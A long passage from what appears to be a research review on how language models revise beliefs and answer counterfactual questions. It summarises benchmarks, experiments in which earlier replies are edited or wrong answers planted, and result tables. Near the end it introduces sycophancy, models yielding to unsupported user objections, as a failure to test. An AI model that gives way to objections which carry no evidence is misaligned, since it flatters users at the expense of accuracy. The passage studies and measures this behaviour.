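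It wouldn't help much to ask the model explicitly what it would have won had it picked DDD on this trial. As far as the published rules show, the decks draw independently, so a bad card from BBB is no evidence about DDD's card. The best answer is whatever the model already expects from DDD, and abduction can't improve it. The second pick therefore measures whether a model drops losing results and has learned which decks are good. Both are useful to measure, but neither requires reasoning about what would have happened.

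The second pick also changes which deck is the best one to start with. Starting with BBB gives the player $100 to keep nine times in ten, and after a loss the player can switch to DDD. This earns an average of $93 per trial (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30), compared with $47.50 for starting with DDD and falling back on CCC. A player who fully understands the game should therefore start every trial with BBB, even though that deck loses money on average. Li and colleagues describe their long-term measure as total earnings in one place and as learning the decks' expected rewards in another. A player who starts with BBB would do well on total earnings but might appear not to have learned the expected rewards.

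### Gambling and reversal scores side by side

Li and colleagues ran both games on the same 16 models, so their appendix allows a rough comparison. Each model played with free answers, where it could write anything, and with direct answers, where it could only name a choice.

| Model | Gambling, free | Reversal, free | Gambling, direct | Reversal, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61 | 72 | 58 | 74 |
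| o1-mini | 40 | 46 | 55 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 60 | 76 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64 | 70 | 64 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 72 | 64 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 74 | 43 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 66 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 70 | 67 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 69 | 49 | 71 |
| Grok 2 | 68 | 73 | 51 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 | 73 | 47 | 68 |
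| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 65 | 63 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29 | 79 | 43 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46 | 70 | 57 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45 | 70 | 37 | 49 |

With free answers, Qwen 2.5 32B had the best reversal score and the worst gambling score. Twelve of the models also played with step-by-step prompts, which makes 44 combinations of model and answer format. Across all of them, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.03, or practically zero. (This uses the detailed table for each game. The paper's summary table gives Grok 2 two reversal scores that seem to belong to DeepSeek-V3.)

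The scores don't establish that revising beliefs and thinking counterfactually are separate abilities. Li and colleagues ran each combination only twice, and changing the answer format alone moved the gambling scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 34 points. Both games also reward a player for dropping a choice that has just lost, so we would expect their scores to correlate somewhat even if no model thought counterfactually. The lack of correlation suggests that noise and differences in scoring hide whatever the two games have in common.

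### Results from the machine not played

A tester can also tell the model what reward the other option would have given. In the 250-trial reversal test described earlier, the researchers had to infer from the models' choices how the models updated their beliefs about the planet they hadn't visited. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, showed their model the results of the option it didn't choose. They tested only Claude 1.3, which newer models replaced long ago.

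In Schubert and colleagues' basic experiment, the model visited four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, which paid either 50 cents or nothing. They fitted the learning formula described earlier to the model's choices. The learning rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. From a starting value of 25 cents, a win therefore raised a machine's value to about 47 cents, while a loss lowered it only to 22.5 cents.

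Next, Schubert and colleagues added a line to the record after each play, telling the model what it would have earned on the other machine. With this information, the model was losing less by the end of a block from choosing the worse machine. But the asymmetry reversed for the machine it hadn't played, where the model learned more from bad results than from good ones. Good results from the chosen machine and bad results from the other both support the model's choice, so they call the pattern confirmation bias. A simpler formula, with one learning rate for confirming results and one for disconfirming results, fitted the choices better.

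In some blocks of the third experiment, half of the visits belonged to another player and were recorded as "someone else played" instead of "you played". For its own choices, the model's learning rates were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news. For the other player's choices, the asymmetry disappeared, and a formula with a single learning rate described the choices best.

These learning rates are inferred from choices, and other habits could produce similar rates. For example, a model that tended to repeat its own choices would also appear to ignore bad outcomes from them. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the pattern. They also trained small networks from scratch to play the same games well, and these networks developed the same asymmetries, so the bias may be a good strategy in these games. People showed similar patterns in the original experiments.

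The experiments also leave out the hardest part of a counterfactual question, which is working out what would have happened. The record already included what the other machine would have paid, so the experiments are evidence only about how a model uses that information.

### Written what-if questions

Most counterfactual tests for language models involve no game at all. The model reads a premise and answers a question about it.

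Some premises contradict what the model learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. In their main experiment, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) a premise and asked whether one event causes another, so random guessing would score 50%.

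| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and near 100% for GPT-5 |

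Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on stored knowledge when a premise contradicts it. Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. However, "no" is a defensible answer to the cactus question, because the premise adds a link from rain to deserts but doesn't cancel the fact that too much water kills a cactus. If many of the contradicting questions are like this one, the 50% overstates the problem. The general finding still fits the biological experiment described earlier, in which agents followed reversed evidence far more often when the researchers hid the gene names.

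*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, avoids the conflict by using invented words such as "Ziklo" for events. It contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions. A typical question lists a chain of five to nine events, each causing the next, and asks whether the last would have occurred if the first had not. Harder versions remove two events at once, add a further supposition, or include an event that influences both the cause and the outcome.

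| Model | Plain question | Causal step-by-step prompt | The researchers' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |

Two doctoral students who knew causal inference scored 97.75% on a sample of 200. The models may still have been able to do the task, although their low scores in the first column look like chance. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, apparently without working anything out. Several models reached about 90% with the prompt by Chen and colleagues, which contains worked examples and tells the model to list the causes, apply the change, follow the consequences and check its work. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models, which write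 out such steps without being told to, would probably do better on the questions without this prompt.

Vashishtha and colleagues object that benchmarks such as CounterBench leave out abduction. A typical question describes every cause, so the model only has to remove one and trace the effects, without inferring anything from an outcome. By this standard, the Eiffel Tower question isn't fully counterfactual either, since there is no past event to reason back from.

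The longest answers come from WhatIfBench, a benchmark from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). It has 220 open questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. No one knows the right answers, so GPT-5.4 graded the explanations. It broke each explanation into causal links and counted how many the text clearly supported. It also scored the whole answer against a list of requirements for that question.

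| Model | Supported links | Requirements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

The final grades correlated with human grades at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported link in the causal explanation. Fewer of these answers drifted away from the premise (15% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude and 36% to 39% for the other models).

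WhatIfBench measures how well a model explains a hypothetical, which is a useful skill but very different from working out whether the other machine would have paid. GPT-5.5's score of 65 therefore doesn't mean that it was right 65% of the time. The first measure counts only links stated in the answer, so a terse but sound answer scores badly, and a well-connected story can score well even if history would have gone another way.

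### Hiding one number

Vashishtha and colleagues restore abduction by leaving out a number that the model must infer. In one problem, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on that price and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The model has to work out the fee from this total to calculate what eleven trays would have cost.

The trays alone come to $350.88 after the discount, so six fees add up to $3 and each fee is 50 cents. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. A second version of the problem describes the same order and has the same answer, but it states the fee, so the model no longer has to infer anything from the bill.

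GPT-4o solved 93% of these problems when it knew the hidden number and 69% when it didn't. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95% and 82%, and Qwen 2.5 72B solved 80% and 73%.

In the main test, the model is given a short computer program, one input and the resulting output, but not the value of a hidden variable. It must then list the outputs that a second input could have produced instead. There may be several valid answers, because more than one hidden value can fit the original input and output. The table shows how often models listed all the valid answers and no others.

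| Model | Simple branches | Longer, nested branches | Three hidden variables | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy for o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25% to 40% lower when the variable was hidden than when it was known. Some of that drop has causes other than weak counterfactual reasoning. Running a program backwards takes more calculation than running it forwards, and there is only one answer when the variable is known. The word problems are a fairer comparison because the bill determines the fee, but they also need extra arithmetic. Testing the models on ordinary algebra problems of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from that arithmetic.

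Using a model to grade the written reasoning did reveal a difference between the two skills. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but were no better at inferring the hidden value and then applying it. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that models could usually identify what a question changed but were weak at inferring the unstated intermediate effects and the outcome.

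Reinforcement learning seems to teach part of the procedure. After training on programs with simple branches, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 14% to 68% on new programs of that kind, and from 18% to 36% on programs with three hidden variables. Training it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised the first score nearly as much, to 59%, but the second only to 23%.

### Asking both questions about the same round

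To compare the two abilities properly, researchers would have a model make a choice, see an unexpected result, revise its forecast and answer a counterfactual question about the same round. They would then rerun the environment to check the counterfactual answer. None of these tests does this, and a non-exhaustive search found no study that does. Vashishtha and colleagues come closest, since they pair their questions and get the answers by running code, but their models never act or revise a forecast.

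The two-machine game could serve as the environment.

1. Before each round, the program draws and stores the results of both machines, including the one the model won't play.
2. The prompt gives the two possible rates, the chance of a swap, and how the machines are linked. The model plays, and the machines swap rates partway through.
3. After some surprising rounds and some ordinary ones, the tester asks three questions, each in a throwaway copy of the conversation. One copy asks for the chance that the other machine pays next round. Another asks for the chance that it would have paid in the round just played. A third reveals the other machine's result before asking the same counterfactual question, to check that the model understands it.

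Storing both results in advance is essential because a rerun with fresh random numbers would show what usually happens on the other machine, which is the forecast and not the counterfactual. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction when they train agents. Their system predicts what another action would have led to under the same randomness, which separates the effect of the action from luck. Reusing the random seed isn't always enough, because if a different choice makes the program draw one more or one fewer random number, every later result changes too.

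A single rerun gives only a win or a loss, but the right answer may be a probability such as 11% or 30%. For the simple game, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability. For a more complicated one, the program can carry out Pearl's three steps by brute force, generating many complete games, keeping those that match everything the model was shown, replaying each with the other choice, and counting the wins.

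The player in the earlier example was 95% sure of the left machine and then lost. If exactly one machine pays and we ignore the chance of a swap, the correct answers are 30% for the next round and 100% for the round just played. Different pairs of answers indicate different faults.

| Forecast | Counterfactual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | Both answers are right |
| 30% | 30% | The model revised its view of the rates but treated the past round as a new one |
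| 23% | 100% | It worked out what happened in the round but learned nothing about the rates |
| 23% | 23% | It ignored the loss |
| 100% | 100% | It took one round's luck for a lasting rule |

The tester should also run the game with independent machines, because a model can get full marks on either version alone by following a fixed rule. It can always answer "the other one would have won" after a loss when exactly one machine pays, or repeat its forecast when the machines are independent. To do well in both versions, it must take account of whether the machines are linked. Similarly, a model must weigh the remaining evidence to handle both withdrawals that preserve the answer and withdrawals that change it.

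Having exactly one machine pay also makes it possible to score the two abilities separately. After a loss, the correct answer to the counterfactual question is 100% whatever the rates are, so a model can get it right even if its belief about the rates is wrong. With independent machines, one wrong belief about the rates would make both answers wrong, and the two abilities would seem more closely related than they are.

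Testers could extend this to agents that use tools, since several research groups already rerun such agents from an earlier point. In *CounterMem*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) take a failed action, such as a faulty database query, and try up to four edited versions from a copy of the original state. They save the successful versions for use in later tasks, which raised the success rate of agents built on gpt-oss-120b by 12.6 percentage points on average. The reruns show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The missing experiment would ask the agent to predict this first, then check its answer against the rerun.

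*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the situation before a chosen step by repeating all the earlier actions, and confirms that every observation is identical. It then changes one action and lets the same agent continue. It also replays the original action as a placebo, because an agent's later steps vary from run to run and one that failed the first time may succeed the second time by luck. If the agent succeeds in six of ten reruns with the new action and four of ten with the original, the new action has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Without the placebo, a tester might have attributed all 60 points to the new action.

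The choice of what-if action can also bias the results. Testers who pick actions after seeing how the run ended may ask mostly about dramatic mistakes. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which trains search agents, avoids this by generating the alternative action from the events before the decision, without access to the action taken or the reward.

Many environments can't be reset, including live websites and conversations with people, but a tester can at least check whether a model's answers in them are consistent. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, answer it again with one thing changed, and then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should match, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to check this. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice,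 or by copying its first answer, which is still in its context when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues suggest generating the three answers separately where copying matters.

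## Finding out whether the model's own earlier answers hold it back

When a model repeats an answer after contrary evidence, it may be anchoring on its earlier output, or it may have misread the evidence, in which case it would give the same answer in a fresh conversation. The transcript doesn't show which, so a tester keeps the evidence fixed, changes only the model's past replies, and asks the last question again.

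### Editing the replies and keeping the evidence

| Version | What the model reads before its final answer | What the version is for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Evidence in pieces, with its own replies in between | Baseline |
| Delete | The same pieces without the replies | Shows whether the replies matter |
| Mask | The same conversation, with the replies inaccessible and all other text in its old position | Checks that deletion didn't help just by moving text |
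| Neutral | A word such as "Noted." in place of each reply | Keeps the alternation of turns |
| Plant | A wrong answer in place of each reply | Shows whether a wrong answer can pull the model |
| List | All the evidence in one message | Shows the cost of receiving evidence in pieces |

The slot machine player's belief in the left machine should fall from 95% to 23% after three losses. Suppose a model's answer is 60%, but drops to 35% when its earlier replies are deleted and to 25% when all the results are given in one message (invented figures). The earlier replies then account for 25 of the 37 points of error, and receiving the results in separate messages accounts for another 10. Real results rarely divide this neatly, because one edit can change the effect of another.

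In a game like this, deleting a model's reply can also delete evidence. If the environment's message is only "You lost", the reply is the only record of which machine the model chose, so the message should include the machine, as in "The left machine lost". The tester also has to replay the recorded results, because a model that picks again may get different ones.

### One answer, shown or hidden

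Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran the simplest version, with a single earlier reply. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options. A second prompt then either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". The same prompt reported the advice of another model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma, disagreed, or was blank. (The other model didn't exist, and the researchers chose its advice.)

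Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see the answer, it changed only after opposing advice, never after agreeing or blank advice. Opposing advice made up a third of the cases, so Gemma must have switched in about 39% of those.

When a model can't see its earlier answer, some of its changes are due to chance. A model that picks one option 80% of the time and the other 20% will give a different answer on 32% of repeats, even with no new evidence. Showing the model its old answer removes this noise, which does no harm if that answer was right. Testing whether anchoring does harm therefore requires measuring accuracy, or distance from the correct belief, as well as how often the answer changes.

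Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes. A model that is 75% sure and hears a 70%-accurate adviser disagree should drop to 56% (0.75 × 0.3 against 0.25 × 0.7) and keep its answer. The models lowered their confidence too much after opposing advice, and they gave it much more weight than agreeing advice. But Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview also became more confident in their earlier answer when they could see it. The first error makes a model revise too much and the second makes it revise too little, so in a test that always shows the old answer, the two could cancel out and produce a revision of about the right size. Hiding the answer would remove the extra confidence but not the overreaction to opposing advice.

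### Clues that arrive one at a time

Scattered evidence is a further problem in longer conversations. Laban and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) split complete tasks into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. Performance fell by 39%, according to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to models answering before they had all the information.

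*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, November 2026) adapted this design to video, with 10,023 questions and 18 models. A typical question is "Which object in this video am I thinking of?", followed by two to seven true clues, such as "It collides with something blue," that together leave only one answer. The model can see the same 24 frames of the video throughout, so it can always check an early guess.

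The models kept 97.0% of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came as a list in one message and 75.2% when they came one per turn. The list format therefore lowered relative accuracy by 3.0 points, and giving the clues one per turn lowered it by another 21.8. In raw accuracy, the conversation lowered the average from 50.0% to 39.3%, and every model lost some accuracy. The relative drop from the conversation was 6.3 points for o3 and 8.0 for Grok-4.3, both with reasoning. It was 19.0 points for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and 42.0 for the small open model InternVL3.5-8B.

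On seven-clue questions about simulated collisions, the models named one candidate in 87% of first replies, while several were still possible. Suresh and colleagues then looked at the turns on which a new clue ruled out an answer that had fit all the earlier clues. The last column is the remainder after the other two, presumably other wrong answers and replies without an answer.

| Model | Repeated the refuted answer | Switched to an answer that fits every clue | Neither |
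|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 54% | 32% |
| Grok-4.3 | 21% | 62% | 18% |
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 63% | 15% | 22% |

The four frontier commercial models repeated a newly refuted answer in 14.7% to 29.4% of cases, and the 14 open models did so in 29.0% to 65.0%. GPT-5.4 repeated refuted answers least often, but Grok-4.3 more often found a valid new answer, which a successful revision also requires.

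These rates don't establish anchoring, because a model that can't see which object hit the blue one may pick the same wrong object every time. Models also dropped a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Repetition may have made the answers harder to drop, but differences in question difficulty could produce the same decline. Suppose models drop a wrong answer 80% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, however often they have given it. If half the questions are of each kind, the average rate falls from 50% to 32% to 24% over three turns, because the easy questions leave the pool first. Suresh and colleagues raise the same concern, and they turned to editing the replies.

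### What deleting the replies recovers

They replayed 3,218 of the conversations for six models and regenerated only the final answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Clue list | One clue per turn | Replies deleted | Replies replaced with "Noted." | Full question repeated at the end | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 15.7 |
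| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.4 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.9 | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 29.4 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.0 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Deleting each model's earlier replies improved its score by 2.4 to 12.1 points. For four of the six models, this recovered 64% to 83% of the gap between the conversation and the clue list. LLaVA recovered only about a third of the gap, while Kimi scored higher than it had with the list. These shares are rough because most of the replayed conversations ended with an extra request to use all the clues, and the list didn't include that request.

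Deleting the model's earlier replies moves the later text to earlier positions, which alone could change what the model computes. Masking the replies avoids this shift, and it raised the five open models' scores by nearly the same amount, 2.2 to 12.6 points. The replies made up only about 1% of the text and video the model processed, so a shorter prompt can't explain much of the gain.

The number of turns did little to lower accuracy. In another version, the model received six turns of filler ("Let me get my thoughts in order first") and then the whole question at once. Five of the six models scored within three points of their single-prompt accuracy. Long conversations seem to lower accuracy when they give the model something to guess about.

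Most of the harm from a reply seems to come from the answer it contains. When Suresh and colleagues cut each reply down to the bare answer, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. In a smaller test with 150 questions and three models, they replaced the replies with analytical-sounding text that named no answer, and this did no measurable harm compared with "Noted."

A neutral word can also cause problems, because the model may copy it. Kimi gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions, which is why its score fell to 7.9%. A tester who had used only this edit would have concluded that Kimi's replies were helping it.

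### Planted answers

Putting the same wrong answer in every reply lowered scores by 2.2 points (GPT-4.1) to 28.9 points (Qwen3-VL-8B). These figures understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the baseline conversations already contained many of the model's own wrong answers. Compared with the conversations without replies, the drop was 7.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 35.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Planting the right answer in the conversation raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 92.7%, although it scored only about 53% when it had all the clues in one prompt. The model was evidently copying the planted answer without checking it against the video. GPT-4.1's score rose only to 59.1%. These results show how strongly planted answers can influence a model, but not how much its own mistakes usually do, since a planted answer is the same on every turn, while real guesses vary and are sometimes right.

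Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the replies made models rely less on the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events, and compared the effect with greying out the same number of other frames. Across seven models, hiding the relevant frames lowered scores by 15.0 points more than hiding other frames in the single prompt, 5.7 points more in the conversation and 13.7 points more in the conversation without replies. This shows that the models relied on their replies, but not that they were wrong to do so. They had written those replies while the whole video was visible, so the replies could contain details that were missing from the greyed-out video.

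In the version closest to a belief-revision test, each new clue depended on the model's last answer and, where possible, ruled it out. The three models tested still scored 10 to 23 points lower than they did with the single prompt. Deleting their earlier replies raised their scores by 6.7 to 14.7 points.

### Telling the model to ignore its answers

Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers would be the simplest fix, but it didn't help the one model that Suresh and colleagues tried it on. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 300 seven-clue questions fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

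Telling a model exactly which of its answers were wrong helped some models more than others. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 11.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1 gained 2.7 points each, which could be due to chance. In a test with 100 questions, LLaVA gained 1 point from the correction and 22 from masking. Masking also doesn't require the user to know which answers were wrong.

The researchers' more elaborate repair, CleanTurn, masks the replies and then adjusts the model's activations towards those it has when it reads all the clues in one message. This improved on masking alone by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 1.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but not measurably for the two InternVL models. For those two, gathering the clues into a fresh prompt beat CleanTurn by 4.4 and 6.0 points. A fresh prompt also works with commercial models whose activations users can't access, as long as there is a record of the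 evidence.

### The same effect in text

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss without video and named it "self-anchored drift". Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of maths word problems when each was given whole in a single prompt, 87.4% when the problem was split into pieces but sent in one message, and 65.9% when the pieces came over several turns. Replacing the model's early replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length brought its predictions closer to those it made from the single prompt.

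They also directly separated the effect of anchoring from that of scattered evidence. They gave the model the complete problem, so it had nothing to piece together, and added a wrong solution as though the model had written it. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. When the user hinted at the same wrong number instead, accuracy fell to 63.1%. These results don't show that the model trusts itself more than the user, because the solution and the hint had different formats, and Lin, Liu and colleagues warn against comparing them. Putting identical text in both roles would show whether it does. Suresh and colleagues partly address this by pasting the whole conversation into one message as a plain transcript. Four of their six models scored within about 1.5 points of their scores in the real conversation, so for those models it mattered little whether the old answers were in separate turns.

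Two prompts gave limited help with the maths problems. Asking the model to wait for all the information before answering raised accuracy from 65.9% to 67.0%, and a prompt to reset before answering raised it to 72.8%. The first result would be evidence against anchoring if the model had made no early guesses, but models often guess early even when told to wait.

Training worked better. A frozen copy of the model is given the clean single prompt, while a trainable copy is given the messy conversation and writes an answer. The frozen copy scores that answer token by token, and training moves the trainable copy's probabilities towards those scores. Accuracy over several turns rose to 82.5%, and accuracy from a single prompt stayed at 90.2%. With the wrong solution planted, the trained model still solved 89.3% of the problems. The training examples were all maths problems, but the average score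 on five other kinds of task also rose, from 36.9 to 49.8. Such training could also teach a model to ignore its useful earlier replies. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested this with tasks that required information from an earlier reply, and accuracy held up, though they describe the check as narrow.

### How many errors come from earlier replies?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's earlier answers hold it back, an effect they call "contextual inertia". They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model usually solved the same problem when given it in a single prompt. They used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each failure. It attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to a mistake in the final turn.

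GPT-4o's judgment that an earlier reply caused an error is weaker evidence than a test that edits the conversation history. In these conversations the model often answers before it has the necessary facts, so there is nearly always a wrong early reply that could explain a later error. If the final answer contains the same mistake, GPT-4o has no way to determine whether the model copied it or made it again. Deleting the earlier replies and counting how many of the errors disappear would give a more reliable figure.

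Another of their results fits anchoring better. GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the previous reply, and the ratings were about as high in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. The models apparently built on their previous reply whether or not it was sound.

To fix this, they use reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for an answer that the original model would find likely if it read everything in a single prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 64% to 86% in conversations that add information, and from 67% to 82% in conversations where the user first states wrong conditions and then corrects them. With only the reward for correct answers, accuracy reached 80% and 84%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary practice at finishing such conversations.

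### Large differences between models

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested nine models on problems with invented words, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from their training. In the "default" problems, a general rule holds until an exception appears, just as we assume a bird can fly until we learn it is a penguin. In the "inheritance" problems, members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The models receive one new fact per turn, and a program computes the correct answer each time.

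The anchoring rate is the share of cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its initial one. The last column gives the model's accuracy when new evidence supported its "yes" answer minus its accuracy when the evidence defeated that answer.

| Model | Anchoring rate, default | Anchoring rate, inheritance | Accuracy gap, default (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% | 67 |
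| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | 94 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 7% | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 34% | 22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 14% | 8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% | 9 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3% | 2% | −1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% | 67 |

An anchoring rate, like the repeat rates in the video study, doesn't show why the model answered as it did, since misreading an exception would raise the rate just as copying an old answer would. The accuracy gap also depends on details of the test. On each turn of the default problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When they moved this question ahead of the main one, the gap for Gemma-4-26B-A4B rose from about zero to 26 points.

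Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, nearly eliminated the problem for Qwen3-32B. In the video study, the two models that lost the least accuracy were also reasoning models. These comparisons don't show whether reasoning helps a model resist its old answer or just helps it apply the new evidence.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5-mini almost never stuck with its initial answer, but when new evidence defeated its "yes", it gave the correct answer only 20% of the time. Attachment to its first answer therefore doesn't explain these failures. On the same turns, it recognised 95% of the time that the evidence weakened the conclusion. It may have changed its answer a turn too late, or moved to "unknown" when the answer was "no".

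### Confidence without new evidence

Anchoring might also make a model more confident in an answer because it keeps discussing that answer. Harshavardhan (2026) predicted this in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* and tested it with neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" These add no evidence, so the model's confidence shouldn't change.

The prediction failed. Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 3.2 points less confident. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.7 and 0.1 points, which could be chance. Claude's drop came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where it averaged 9.4 points. Each model answered only 15 questions, five of which were open-ended, so a few unusual answers could produce this drop. It's also unclear how Harshavardhan measured the change, since the follow-up question about confidence appeared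 only once in each conversation. He recommends resetting the conversation from time to time but didn't test whether that helps.

### Where anchoring is not the main cause

The strongest evidence against anchoring comes from tasks in which models revise too much. In the withdrawal experiments described earlier, models often dropped an answer that was still correct. In the simplest of those tasks, blocking access to that answer made almost no difference. In the household simulation, cutting the history didn't fix most of the lapses either.

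Even in the video study, where deleting old replies clearly helped, repeating the full question at the end also helped, with every old reply still in place. Repeating the question gained 11.7 points for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 10.0 for deletion. For LLaVA and Kimi, the two edits were about equally good. Those models may have had trouble collecting clues from several messages, or restating all the clues may have outweighed the old answers. Suresh and colleagues caution that the gains from different edits can't be added together.

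A tester should therefore run the list version alongside the edited conversations. If the model does just as badly when it gets all the evidence in one message, with no earlier replies, then neither its old answers nor getting the evidence in pieces explains the poor performance. The tester should then check whether the model understood the task.

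## Ruling out other explanations of a pass or a failure

A model can pass a belief-revision test without weighing the evidence, for example by changing its answer whenever someone tells it that it is wrong. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, such as leaving out a tag that the scoring program needs. A few extra runs can rule out most of these explanations.

### Did the model only do as it was told?

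Suppose a model has just bet on the left slot machine. It might then receive a bare result from the environment ("The left machine lost"), an explicit correction ("Correction: the left machine lost the last round, it didn't win"), or an unsupported objection ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). The objection contains no evidence about the machines, so a model that weighs evidence should respond to the result and the correction but hardly at all to the objection. Researchers call giving way to such objections sycophancy.

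*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small open models respond to objections and to evidence. The objection proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" The evidence was a reference note, which the user either passed on as a note or stated as a personal opinion ("I think ..."). The figures are averages over four question sets.

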